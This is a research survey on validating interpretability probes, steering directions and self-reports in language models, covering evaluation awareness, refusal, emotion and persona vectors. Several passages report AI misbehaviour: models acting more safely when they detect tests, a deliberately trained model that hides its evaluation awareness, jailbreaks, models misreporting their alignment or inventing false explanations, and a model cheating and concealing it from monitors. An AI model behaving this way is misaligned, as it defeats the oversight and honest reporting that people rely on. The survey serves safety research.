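Text can predict a behavior even when the model never mentions it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user asks the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although there is only one. The study labeled the unnecessary questions using a rule that had access to the item each request referred to. Probes on the last prompt position then predicted whether the agent would ask, with AUROCs between 0.997 and 1.0 at their best layers on all five models.

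The researchers also trained a classifier on the prompt's text alone, using word counts and simple facts about the items. It scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on one of the models. The agents always chose their most probable next word, so the prompt fully determined what they would do, and a text classifier could be expected to score well. Zavattari and colleagues therefore did not treat the probe's accuracy by itself as evidence that they had found the computation behind the decision.

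### Evaluation awareness that a model does not mention

Models can often recognize when they are being tested, and some behave more safely when they do. Developers usually measure this evaluation awareness with a judge that searches the model's reasoning for remarks about tests. If such remarks become rarer, the model may be recognizing fewer tests or mentioning fewer of the ones it recognizes.

The UK AI Security Institute found that two measures of evaluation awareness moved in opposite directions between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking afterwards doesn't show whether the model recognized the evaluation at the time, because the question itself may prompt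 the recognition. Knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark doesn't show this either, because the model may have taken the prompt for an ordinary request.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, reported these figures and tried to create the missing label. They built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behavior, in two stages:

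1. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional series of models called X100, which add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation.
2. They trained the model on edited transcripts. Another model had removed the reasoning about evaluations and about the sign, but the sign itself stayed in the answers to test questions.

The training mostly worked. Across 16 datasets, remarks that a question looked like a test fell from 10.1% of reasoning traces to 3.4%, and remarks that the user meant to evaluate the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. When the prompt identified the model as an X100, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and in 14.8% of answers to real user messages from the WildChat collection. The rate fell below 1% on every dataset when the model was told that it was not in an evaluation, and rose from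 5.0% to 94.3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when it was told that it was.

The researchers then used ten linear probes to predict whether the sign would appear. They fitted all ten to the original model, so that none could learn what the sign meant. Four were directions from contrast pairs, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six came from the original model's reasoning on eight benchmarks. A judge model marked the sentences that mentioned a test, and the researchers used the activations just before the first such sentence as positive examples. The negative examples came from sentences of similar length and format in reasoning that never mentioned a test. The judge agreed with a human reader on 47 of 50 reasoning traces.

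These six probes used two fitting methods for each of three labels: remarks about test-like questions, remarks about the user's intent, and either kind of remark. The table gives median AUROCs over four datasets just before the model starts to reason, where the researchers found the strongest signal.

| Probes | Source of the labels | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Four contrast directions | Prompts that state the situation | 0.445 to 0.555 |
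| Three differences of averages | Judge reading the model's reasoning | 0.519 to 0.661 |
| Three trained classifiers | Judge reading the model's reasoning | 0.477 to 0.635 |

Even the best probe may not have detected anything related to evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues put 12 neutral directions through the same procedure for choosing a layer, and the 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores was 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661.

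The best probe's results also varied by dataset. It reached 0.794 on WildChat and 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness. The BBH score means little, because every prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

Two other tools did not solve the problem. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later. The best of 22 ways of scoring words related to evaluation or deployment had a median AUROC of 0.717. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632, while a copy without that training reached 0.580. The researchers chose the best version of each tool by its score on the organism, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

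The probes may have failed for several reasons. The six probes based on reasoning were trained on moments when the model was about to write about a test, so they may have detected the coming remark rather than the model's recognition of the test. The organism had learned not to make such remarks. Its training may also have changed its activations enough to mislead probes fitted to the original model.

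A third possibility is that the labels mark different kinds of awareness. The sign appeared on 72.4% of the prompts where the original model had remarked on a test-like question, and on 16.5% of the rest. It appeared on only 10.6% of the prompts where the model had remarked on the user's intent, and on 23.7% of the rest. A probe for suspicion about intent could therefore be accurate and still fail to predict the sign.

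The direction built from sixteen contrast pairs had a median AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Yet steering with it, by adding it to the activations at six layers, raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. This makes the low AUROC harder to interpret, because a direction that can change a behavior may still be useless for predicting when it will occur.

Donnelly and colleagues call the sign a ground-truth label, but it comes from the model's output. Its value as a label depends on whether it follows what the model takes its situation to be. The evidence for this is good on benchmark questions but weak on agent tasks, where the sign appeared in at most 6.3% of cases even after the prompt announced an evaluation. The experiment also covers only one model and one training recipe. In some ways it was an easy test, because the model organism responded to conspicuous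 cues and still expressed its awareness through the sign. A model that never expressed its awareness would be harder to study.

### How the choice of label changes the concept

*Evaluation awareness* covered two things that proved to be distinct once the researchers labeled them separately. A "refusal direction" can also cover two things. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) builds one as the difference between averages over 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. The direction is named after the model's behavior, but the labels describe the requests. Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so these examples alone cannot show whether the direction stands for harmfulness or for refusal.

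In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for each of the exceptions, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

The answer depended on the position in the prompt. At the last word of the user's request, both groups were closer to requests that matched them in harmfulness. At the last of the formatting markers between the request and the model's reply, they were closer to requests the model had handled the same way, by refusing or complying. The researchers therefore built a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama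 2.

The grouping has another possible explanation, which the summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges. A model might accept a harmful request because it has misjudged it as harmless, in which case the second position would also encode harmfulness. Steering alone does not resolve this, because adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers therefore changed the task so that recognizing harm required an agreeable answer. They described a request and asked whether it could cause harm, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Slides by Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

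| Request | Change to the activations | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Add harmfulness | No | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add refusal | No | No |
| Make a bomb | Subtract harmfulness | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Add refusal | Certainly | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict on the cake request. Adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No", meaning harmless, to both requests, including the one about the bomb. The simplest explanation is that the refusal direction makes words of refusal more likely, whatever they mean in context.

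This difference matters most with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. If an auditor uses refusal as the label for recognizing harm, every successful jailbreak counts as a failure to recognize harm. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its internal harmfulness signal almost unchanged.

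They turned this signal into a detector for harmful requests. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness label came from outside the model, so the detector's output could conflict with the model's behavior. *HARC* (2026) builds on the same separation with a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions to make models safer.

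**Harmful behavior and self-assessment.** An auditor might instead ask a model whether it is misaligned and use its answers as labels. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested how well such answers match behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. Such training can make a model harmful on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment.

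The researchers showed each model a description of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of runs. The models trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice always chose the aligned one, so an auditor who relied on their self-reports would have considered them safe. But when each model answered 350 questions ten times, a judge found that these three had given at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions.

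In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues built two directions for each model. One came from the contrast between answers that a judge scored as harmful and the rest, and the other from the contrast between answers in which the model assessed itself as misaligned and those in which it did not. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every model. Probes for harmful behavior reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.95 on their own task, and probes for self-assessment mostly exceeded 0.9 on theirs, but neither kind transferred reliably to the other task.

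The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, and these two came from different tasks with different kinds of text. The researchers averaged activations over the words of each answer, so the self-assessment probe may have detected only what the model had just written about itself. The angle was also similar in the models whose self-reports matched their behavior, so it cannot explain why the other models' reports did not match. The failure to transfer is more useful to an auditor, because it shows that a probe trained on self-assessments should not substitute for one trained on behavior.

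**Asking a question and finding a request unclear.** Zavattari and colleagues found a similar separation in their agents. If an agent asks which draft the user means, an auditor might infer that it finds the request ambiguous. The researchers had written an ambiguous and a clear version of each request, so their ambiguity label did not depend on the agent. In four of the five models, a probe trained on this label classified the request as clear from the activations even when the agent asked about it. In the two models where the researchers tested it, shifting the activations further toward "clear" removed at most one unnecessary question out of 74.

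The fifth model, Phi-4, was much less certain when it asked questions, so they may have reflected real doubt. Labels based on behavior alone would have put all five models in the same category.

### Labels from experiments on the model

Researchers can get some labels only by changing something and running the model again. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check whether a model's written reasoning describes how it reached its answer.

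In one task, the model multiplies two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and adding them. For 47 × 36, these are 282 and 1,410, which add to 1,692. A judge cannot tell from the written work whether the model added the numbers or recalled the answer. Hong and colleagues changed one partial product slightly and let the model continue. If 282 becomes 285 and the model then writes 1,695, its answer depends on the numbers it wrote. If it still writes 1,692, it probably got the answer some other way.

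The researchers used these outcomes as labels for a probe on the activations just before the sum. In a second task, the prompt for a multiple-choice question included a misleading hint. They compared the probability of the suggested answer with and without the hint, and labeled the model as influenced if the difference exceeded a threshold. On new examples across all the tasks, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.91.

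The probes' results often conflicted with the written reasoning. In 23.6% of multiplications by Qwen3-8B, the written numbers added up correctly although the probe indicated that the model had not used them. The hint influenced Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 in 38% to 39% of cases, according to the probe, but the models acknowledged it in their reasoning in only 29% and 23% of those cases, respectively. Some of these conflicts must be probe errors.

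Such labels still come from the model's outputs, but the experimenter decides what to change, and comparing two runs gives information that a single transcript does not. A probe trained on these labels is therefore not trained only to repeat what the model wrote about its reasoning. However, the labels show only whether the output depends on what was changed. Hong and colleagues labeled every case where the sum did not follow the change as direct recall, which would include cases where the model noticed the altered number and corrected it, or tried to add the numbers and made a mistake.

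Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, made labels by deleting steps from the reasoning of five models on math problems. They accepted a shortened chain if the model still reached the correct answer in at least four of five attempts and the chain remained reasonably probable as text. They labeled the steps that survived the deletions as important. A measure of influence computed inside the model determined the order of deletion, so they repeated the experiment with other labels to check for circularity.

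Probes predicted these labels with at least 80% accuracy from activations recorded before the model had written the later steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from the text, was right at most 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that activations contain information about importance that the text does not reveal.

The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on the labels and the judge was not. Another result in the paper is also evidence against that conclusion. When a second model processed the same reasoning, probes on its activations predicted the first model's labels equally well. The second model received only the text, so the text must have contained the information, though in a form that the judge and simpler classifiers could not easily use. Ashuach and colleagues used the same second-model comparison to separate a model's private knowledge from the difficulty of a question.

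### What the control experiments rule out

A high score can come from the wording of the prompt, from the way the researcher chose the probe, or from features that any capable model would compute. Each control addresses one of these explanations.

| Control | What a good result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and train again | The procedure gives high scores for any labels | The probe uses real but irrelevant cues, such as wording |
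| Train a classifier on the text alone | Simple features of the text explain the score | A better reader could find the answer in the text |
| Remove text that mentions the behavior | The probe depends on that text | Other wording gives the behavior away |
| Use a network with random weights | Any network that processes the text would do as well | The probe uses a learned feature unrelated to the behavior |
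| Use another model's activations | The information is available to any model that reads the text | The model has the information but does not use it |
| Steer with the probe's direction and with random ones | The direction has no special effect on the behavior | The direction stands for a different concept |

Shuffled labels can expose double dipping, such as using the test data to choose the best of many layers. Zavattari and colleagues averaged over five shuffles and also ran a stricter check of their code. The two versions of each request began with the same instruction and differed only in the items listed after it. The activations at the instruction's last word were therefore identical, so if a probe for ambiguity had scored above chance there, it would have meant the code had a bug.

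Controls often give a mixed result. When Nikankin and colleagues used a network with random weights, their probes did worse than on trained models but still better than chance. So part of the original score came from the text, not from anything the model had learned. An auditor should compare a probe with the strongest of these controls rather than with chance (0.5).

Zavattari and colleagues relied most on steering. They shifted the activations along the probe's direction just before the agent replied. A large shift turned 72% to 100% of unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model, but they tested random directions only with a smaller shift. At that smaller size, the probe's direction changed 12% to 20% of decisions on four models and 75% on Phi-4, while random directions at the same layers changed none.

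They also tested a direction built from two instructions, one telling the agent always to ask and the other telling it never to ask. This direction was meant to represent the style of the reply and carried no information about whether a request was ambiguous. On Google's Gemma 2, with the smaller shift, it changed all 76 decisions, while the probe's direction changed nine. Steering showed that both directions affected the agent's decision, but not that the probe had found anything more specific than a tendency to reply with a question.

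## Steering directions built from model-written text

A direction's name is especially hard to trust when a language model wrote the text used to compute the direction. An auditor looking for flattery or fear seldom has thousands of labeled examples, but a model can easily write them. The auditor then computes a direction from that text, names it after the trait in the writing prompt, and checks the name by steering.

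### A direction in two dimensions

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with only two activations. Suppose the first rises when a reply is flattering and the second when its tone is enthusiastic. An auditor has two flattering replies, at (5, 4) and (7, 6), and two frank ones, at (2, 0) and (4, 2). The averages are (6, 5) and (3, 1), so the difference-of-means direction is

d = (6, 5) − (3, 1) = (3, 4)

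The direction (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a reply's score is three times its first activation plus four times its second, divided by five. The average flattering reply scores 7.6 and the average frank one 2.6. A cutoff halfway between them, at 5.1, classifies all four examples correctly.

The direction fails on replies whose tone doesn't match how flattering they are. A flattering reply in a dry tone, at (6, 1), scores 4.4, while a frank but enthusiastic one, at (3, 5), scores 5.8, so the detector gets both wrong. This happens because subtracting averages keeps everything that differs between the two sets of text, and the sets differed more in tone than in flattery.

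Steering by adding d once moves the average frank reply from (3, 1) to (6, 5), the position of the average flattering reply. The output becomes more flattering, as expected from the direction's name, but also more enthusiastic. An auditor who checks only for flattery will see the test succeed and miss the change in enthusiasm, which is the larger part of the direction.

### Where a model's idea of the trait enters

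In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this construction for character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. The table is based on the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and a description in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026).

| Step | Carried out by | Idea of the trait that enters |
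|---|---|---|
| Name the trait and describe it briefly | A person | The person's definition |
| Write five pairs of opposed instructions, forty questions and a scoring guide | A second model | Its reading of the description |
| Answer half of the questions under every instruction, ten times each | The audited model | Its idea of how someone with the trait would write |
| Keep the answers whose trait score fits the instruction | A judge model | The judge's idea of the trait |
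| Subtract the average activations and choose the layer where steering works best | Arithmetic, then the judge | The judge's idea, through the choice of layer |
| Steer the model and score its answers to the other questions | The judge | The judge's idea again |

Before filtering, there are 1,000 answers on each side (5 instructions × 20 questions × 10 attempts). The only human input about the trait is a short description, and models supply the rest. The same judge filters the answers used to build the direction and scores the steered model. If it wrongly rates long reassurances as empathetic, it will select reassuring answers for the direction and then give high scores to a steered model that produces more of them.

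The same vector can serve as a monitor. According to the textbook, projecting the activations at the last word of the prompt onto it predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait, so an auditor could flag the answer before the model writes it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the recipe to audit models, building vectors for 53 traits and classifying how each model responds as the steering gets stronger.

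*PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering vectors still worked on Llama-3-8B when other models, including small open ones, wrote the contrasting instructions, so the vectors probably don't depend on one model's phrasing. But language models learn from similar text and may share a stereotype of an outgoing or a careless person. Swapping one model for another would not reveal that stereotype.

Kocielnik and colleagues built a trait vector for risk-taking with a simplified method that used twelve fixed questions, one answer per prompt and no judge to filter the answers. The questions came from work on general personality and covered topics such as deadlines and planning, so the "risk-seeking" answers emphasized spontaneity and the "cautious" ones emphasized organization. Steering with the vector raised the model's self-reported conscientiousness along with every other trait score, although the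 answers suggested it would lower conscientiousness. The vector seems to have captured a general readiness to agree with descriptions of oneself rather than risk-taking.

Some of the answers used to build that vector began with a disclaimer that the model, as an AI, had no personal experiences. The judge in the original recipe could have removed those answers, so filtering is useful even though it introduces the judge's criteria for the trait.

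### Counting the money

Measuring what a steered model chooses can reduce the dependence on a judge. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) measures these choices in classic games from economics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, and Qwen 2.5-7B answered each one under five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the one given under an altruistic instruction scored at least 50 and the other scored less than 50.

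In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at strength 3. GPT-4.1-mini also extracted these amounts from the answers, but extracting a number doesn't require judging what counts as altruism. This is good evidence that the vector affects more than the model's tone.

The ratings exaggerated the effect in another game, where the model has cost the other player $100 and chooses how much to pay back. Between no steering and strength 5, the judge's altruism ratings tripled while the payment rose by only half. Steering in the opposite direction did not reliably make the model selfish. Its offers in two games rose again beyond a strength of −2, so the vector is not a simple scale from selfish to generous.

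When the model was steered with a forgiveness vector, the judge rated its answers as more forgiving in every game, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. After a betrayal in the Trust Game, for example, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious $30 or so. Without steering, it more often sympathized with the other player and considered what it could gain by investing. If Sun and Zhang had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that the vector worked. They acknowledge that using GPT-4.1-mini as both trait rater and game judge may make parts of the study circular.

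Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar gap on a larger scale. They compared nine ways of building a direction for risk-taking on four open models, using two personality questionnaires and two games in which a player can keep going for more reward at a growing risk of loss. Directions built from descriptions of people, including their persona vector, shifted questionnaire answers clearly more than random directions did in 31 of 40 comparisons, but did so for game behavior in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices in a game changed game behavior in all 16 comparisons but hardly affected questionnaire answers.

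### Emotion directions and their authors

Researchers have examined emotion directions especially closely. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not release their code or their stories, so other researchers had to reconstruct the experiment. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, lays out the procedure:

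1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 12 short stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 everyday topics, or 205,200 in all. Each story follows a character who feels the emotion, but may not use the word for it or a direct synonym.
2. The model under study reads the stories. The researcher averages its activations from the fiftieth word or word fragment onward, by which point the emotion should be clear.
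3. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over the stories for all emotions.
4. The researcher removes from every vector the main patterns of activation on emotionally neutral dialogues, because these patterns are unlikely to concern emotion.

The vectors were arranged much as psychologists arrange emotions. The axis along which they varied most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second axis correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or how intense it is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) adds that steering with the vectors changed the model's preferences and made misbehavior such as blackmail more frequent.

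In that study, Claude both wrote the stories and read them. The vector for fear therefore records what Claude's activations have in common when it reads Claude's own portrayals of frightened people. Van der Ben and colleagues separated the two roles. Two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories per emotion, and each then read both collections. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer:

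| Reader | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence appears in every row, so it does not depend on a model reading its own writing. How well a model recovers arousal depends mostly on which model wrote the stories. Both readers recovered it poorly from Apertus's stories and about twice as well or better from Gemma's. Apertus recovered arousal from Gemma's stories better than Gemma did. An auditor who had tested Apertus only on its own stories might have concluded that it barely represents arousal. The more likely problem is that those stories varied too little in arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect this but have not analyzed the stories to confirm it.

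These numbers are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of 31 or 40 layers. When Gemma processed the stories by Apertus, the correlation with valence fell from its peak to almost zero by layer 18. Both collections also came from models, and two models can describe emotion in similar ways. The researchers say that stories independent of any model would be a stronger control.

### How much is in the words alone

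Hollowell also used stories written by Claude, but ran them through a different model, the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no training as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of 205,200 stories. Hollowell checked 300 of them by hand, and 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

At a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. The valence result held across later layers and smaller sets of emotions, but the arousal result appeared only in the later layers and only when the analysis covered all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27, the median correlation for arousal was 0.43. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated, even though his 0.67 is slightly above the original 0.66.

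Hollowell's most useful control for an auditor applied the whole recipe to the model's static embeddings instead of its activations. A static embedding is a fixed list of numbers that a language model looks up for each word or word fragment before any layer computes anything, so it is the same regardless of the surrounding text. The correlation with valence was still 0.48, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at the later layer. Only arousal was largely missing, with a correlation of 0.18.

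Much of the arrangement therefore comes from the vocabulary of the stories. Claude could not write "afraid", but it could describe body language and physical sensations, and the words for these carry much of the same information. The contrast with arousal is evidence in the other direction, because to recover intensity the model has to compute something beyond the individual words.

Hollowell also ran the vectors over 47,274 documents that Claude had not written for the study. The high-scoring passages were usually emotional and matched the vector's name. But for 90 of the 171 vectors, the single highest score fell on a numeral, punctuation mark, blank space or function word. In 148 cases, a document in a vector's top twenty contained its emotion word, but the score peaked on that word in only 9 of them. Sixteen vectors for varieties of fear mostly responded to the same few passages, and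 Hollowell likens them to one "racing-heart detector". The vectors are better at finding emotional passages than at distinguishing fright from panic or showing which word expresses the emotion.

### What human ratings can check

The ratings in these studies come from people who judged emotion words. Hollowell used norms from 1977 that cover 45 of the 171 words. When he shuffled the ratings among the words 5,000 times, no shuffle matched the real correlation for either axis. So the arrangement of the vectors agrees with human judgment, and this doesn't depend on a judge model's opinion.

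Correlating the vectors with the ratings tests their overall arrangement, but not whether each vector has the right name. If the vectors for two emotions with similar ratings were swapped, the correlations would hardly change. The ratings also can't distinguish a representation of fear from a representation of how people write about fear. The static embeddings show this, because they agree fairly well with the valence ratings even though they contain no information about what happens in a story.

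The ratings also don't show whether the model is in any emotional state. The stories are about characters, and Hollowell notes that a single direction does not record who has the emotion. A high score for desperation could reflect a character in a novel, an upset user, or something about the model's own situation. The base version of Gemma produced the same broad arrangement without any training as an assistant, so finding it in an assistant is no evidence that the assistant feels or functions as the emotion names suggest. Discussing Anthropic's study, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that Claude represents emotion concepts but argues that a functional emotion would also have to reorganize how the system processes information.

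### What steering establishes

Neither replication steered its model, so neither tested whether the vectors affect behavior. Steering can do that, but it is a weaker test of a direction's name than it seems. Let g list how strongly each activation affects some behavior. For a small push of strength α along d, the behavior changes by about

α(g · d)

In the two-dimensional example, suppose only the first activation affects how much a model flatters, so g is (1, 0). A push along d = (3, 4) changes flattery by 3α. A push of the same length along flattery alone, (5, 0), would change it by 5α. The mixed direction has 60% of the full effect, although its larger component is tone. Any direction that overlaps with g will pass the test if the push is strong enough.

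Outperforming random directions is a low bar, because they barely overlap with g. Directions for related concepts make a harder comparison.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) report evidence on both sides in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They avoided model-written text by building directions for eight emotions from short, human-labeled texts. They had two small Qwen models classify tweets and film reviews as positive or negative. Pushing the models' activations toward joy made the models favor "positive", and pushing them toward sadness made the models favor "negative". A general valence direction, the positive emotions minus the negative ones, moved the verdicts more than any of 50 random directions at every strength tested.

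But this was true only after the researchers removed the main pattern of activation on neutral text. Before that step, the valence direction always had a smaller effect than the strongest random direction. Both versions came from the same labels and model, so human labels alone did not guarantee a good direction. A direction built from the sentiment labels themselves always had the largest effect.

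Steering also does not show what a model normally uses. It can push activations to values they would never take in ordinary use, and Sun and Zhang saw answers become less coherent at high steering strengths. Removing a direction is a better test of normal use, because behavior should get worse if the model relies on that direction. Khan and colleagues removed the part of the activations that lies along the emotion directions and compared this with removing random parts that changed the activations by about the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion part lowered the two models' accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random parts did. On film reviews, the extra loss was at most 0.7 points, which could be chance given the number of tests.

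Even the result on tweets does not establish that the models use emotion. The emotion directions together contained 57% to 67% of the ordinary sentiment direction for tweets, compared with about 1% or less for random sets of directions. Removing them therefore also removes much of the model's representation of whether a text is positive. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not found a mechanism specific to emotion. Similarly, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats persona vectors as a useful summary of a representation, not a complete account of the mechanism.

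One of the risk directions that Kocielnik and colleagues tested came from instructions such as to flip as many cards as possible. Only directions of this kind shifted both questionnaire answers and behavior in the games, which looked like evidence of a shared disposition to take risks. But when the researchers removed twelve simpler features from these directions, including a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behavior remained. Most of what had looked like risk-taking was a tendency to choose bigger numbers, which produces the same moves in a game about how many cards to flip.

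The directions built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, so they depended less on such shortcuts. But only 7% of the effect carried over when the researchers applied them to the other game. The directions steered play in one game very effectively but didn't represent risk-taking in general. An auditor can detect this error by testing the directions on a second task that should respond to the same trait, without relying on any model's opinion of the trait.

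In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that emotion may be the wrong kind of label for emotion vectors. A model may instead represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories will partly overlap with these features. Steering with the vector would then work as a proxy only where emotion and situation go together.

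Peiris applies this to Anthropic's report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. The score for desperation rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. Relief would explain the fall, but so would the model no longer being stuck. In other tests, vectors for paranoia and perfectionism both made the model more careful before destructive actions. Since one is an emotion and the other a character trait, Peiris suggests that both shifted the model toward treating its situation as risky. But almost any change in behavior can be redescribed as a change of situation, which weakens this reading.

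The two accounts make different predictions for episodes in which the model hid what it had done. Anthropic's report uses a different tool to find internal features for concealment and avoiding suspicion in these episodes, but gives no emotion scores for the episodes. If the emotion scores did not change while those features were active, a monitor that relied on emotion vectors would miss the concealment, even if the vectors had steered the model well in other cases.

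## Asking the model to describe itself

Instead of using probes or directions, an auditor can ask the model whether its answer is right, what it is thinking about, or how training has changed it. Such reports can be badly wrong, as Weckauff and colleagues found with models that called themselves aligned while giving harmful answers. Most research on self-reports therefore uses cases where the researchers already know the truth.

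### Estimating whether an answer is right

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described two ways to get a model's estimate of its own accuracy. In the first, P(True), they have the model answer a question, then show it the question and its answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is true or false. The estimate is the probability the model gives to "True".

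The second, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates, before the model has proposed an answer, whether it can answer the question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question, checked them against an answer key, and trained the model to predict how often it was right.

Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. P(IK) carried over partly to new kinds of questions, but its calibration suffered. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy:

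P(answer is correct | stated confidence is p) = p

Measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy requires an answer key. Agreement, the share of repeated attempts in which the model gives the same answer, can be measured from its outputs alone. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and repeats its usual answer in 90% of further attempts, so its confidence matches its agreement exactly. If misconceptions make 300 of the usual answers wrong, its accuracy is 70%, and the 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy can't be detected from its outputs.

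P(True) can drift toward measuring agreement among a model's answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged an answer more accurately after seeing several of their other attempts at the question. The other attempts help when wrong answers vary and the right one recurs, but if the model keeps making the same mistake, they make that mistake look more credible.

Calibration is not enough either. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

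More recent results are mixed. In the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, a probe ranked answers better than the models' own grading did. Models also have trouble reporting what influenced an answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint. The answer would have changed in about half the cases, but the model predicted a change only 0.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on the results of such experiments raised the share of fully correct predictions from 30.2% to 62.7%.

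Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for large prime numbers and gave it a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. The researchers knew this explanation was false because they had confirmed that the model could not answer without the hint. Both models are small, so these results may not hold for larger ones.

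### Reporting an injected concept

Self-reports about internal states are harder to check, because nobody has an answer key for what a model is representing at a given moment. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such a key by putting a known concept into the activations:

1. Build a direction for a concept, such as oceans, by contrasting activations.
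2. Add the direction to the activations while asking the model whether it notices an injected thought.
3. Record whether the model reports one and whether it names the right concept.
4. Repeat the question without an injection to count false reports.

The researcher chooses the injected concept, so it serves as a ground-truth label that does not depend on anything the model writes. The label is imperfect because the injected direction, like other steering directions, can carry unrelated features. The injection also steers the output, so a model injected with "ocean" may write the word without detecting the injection. If the model reports something unusual before it names the concept, that report is therefore better evidence of detection than the name alone.

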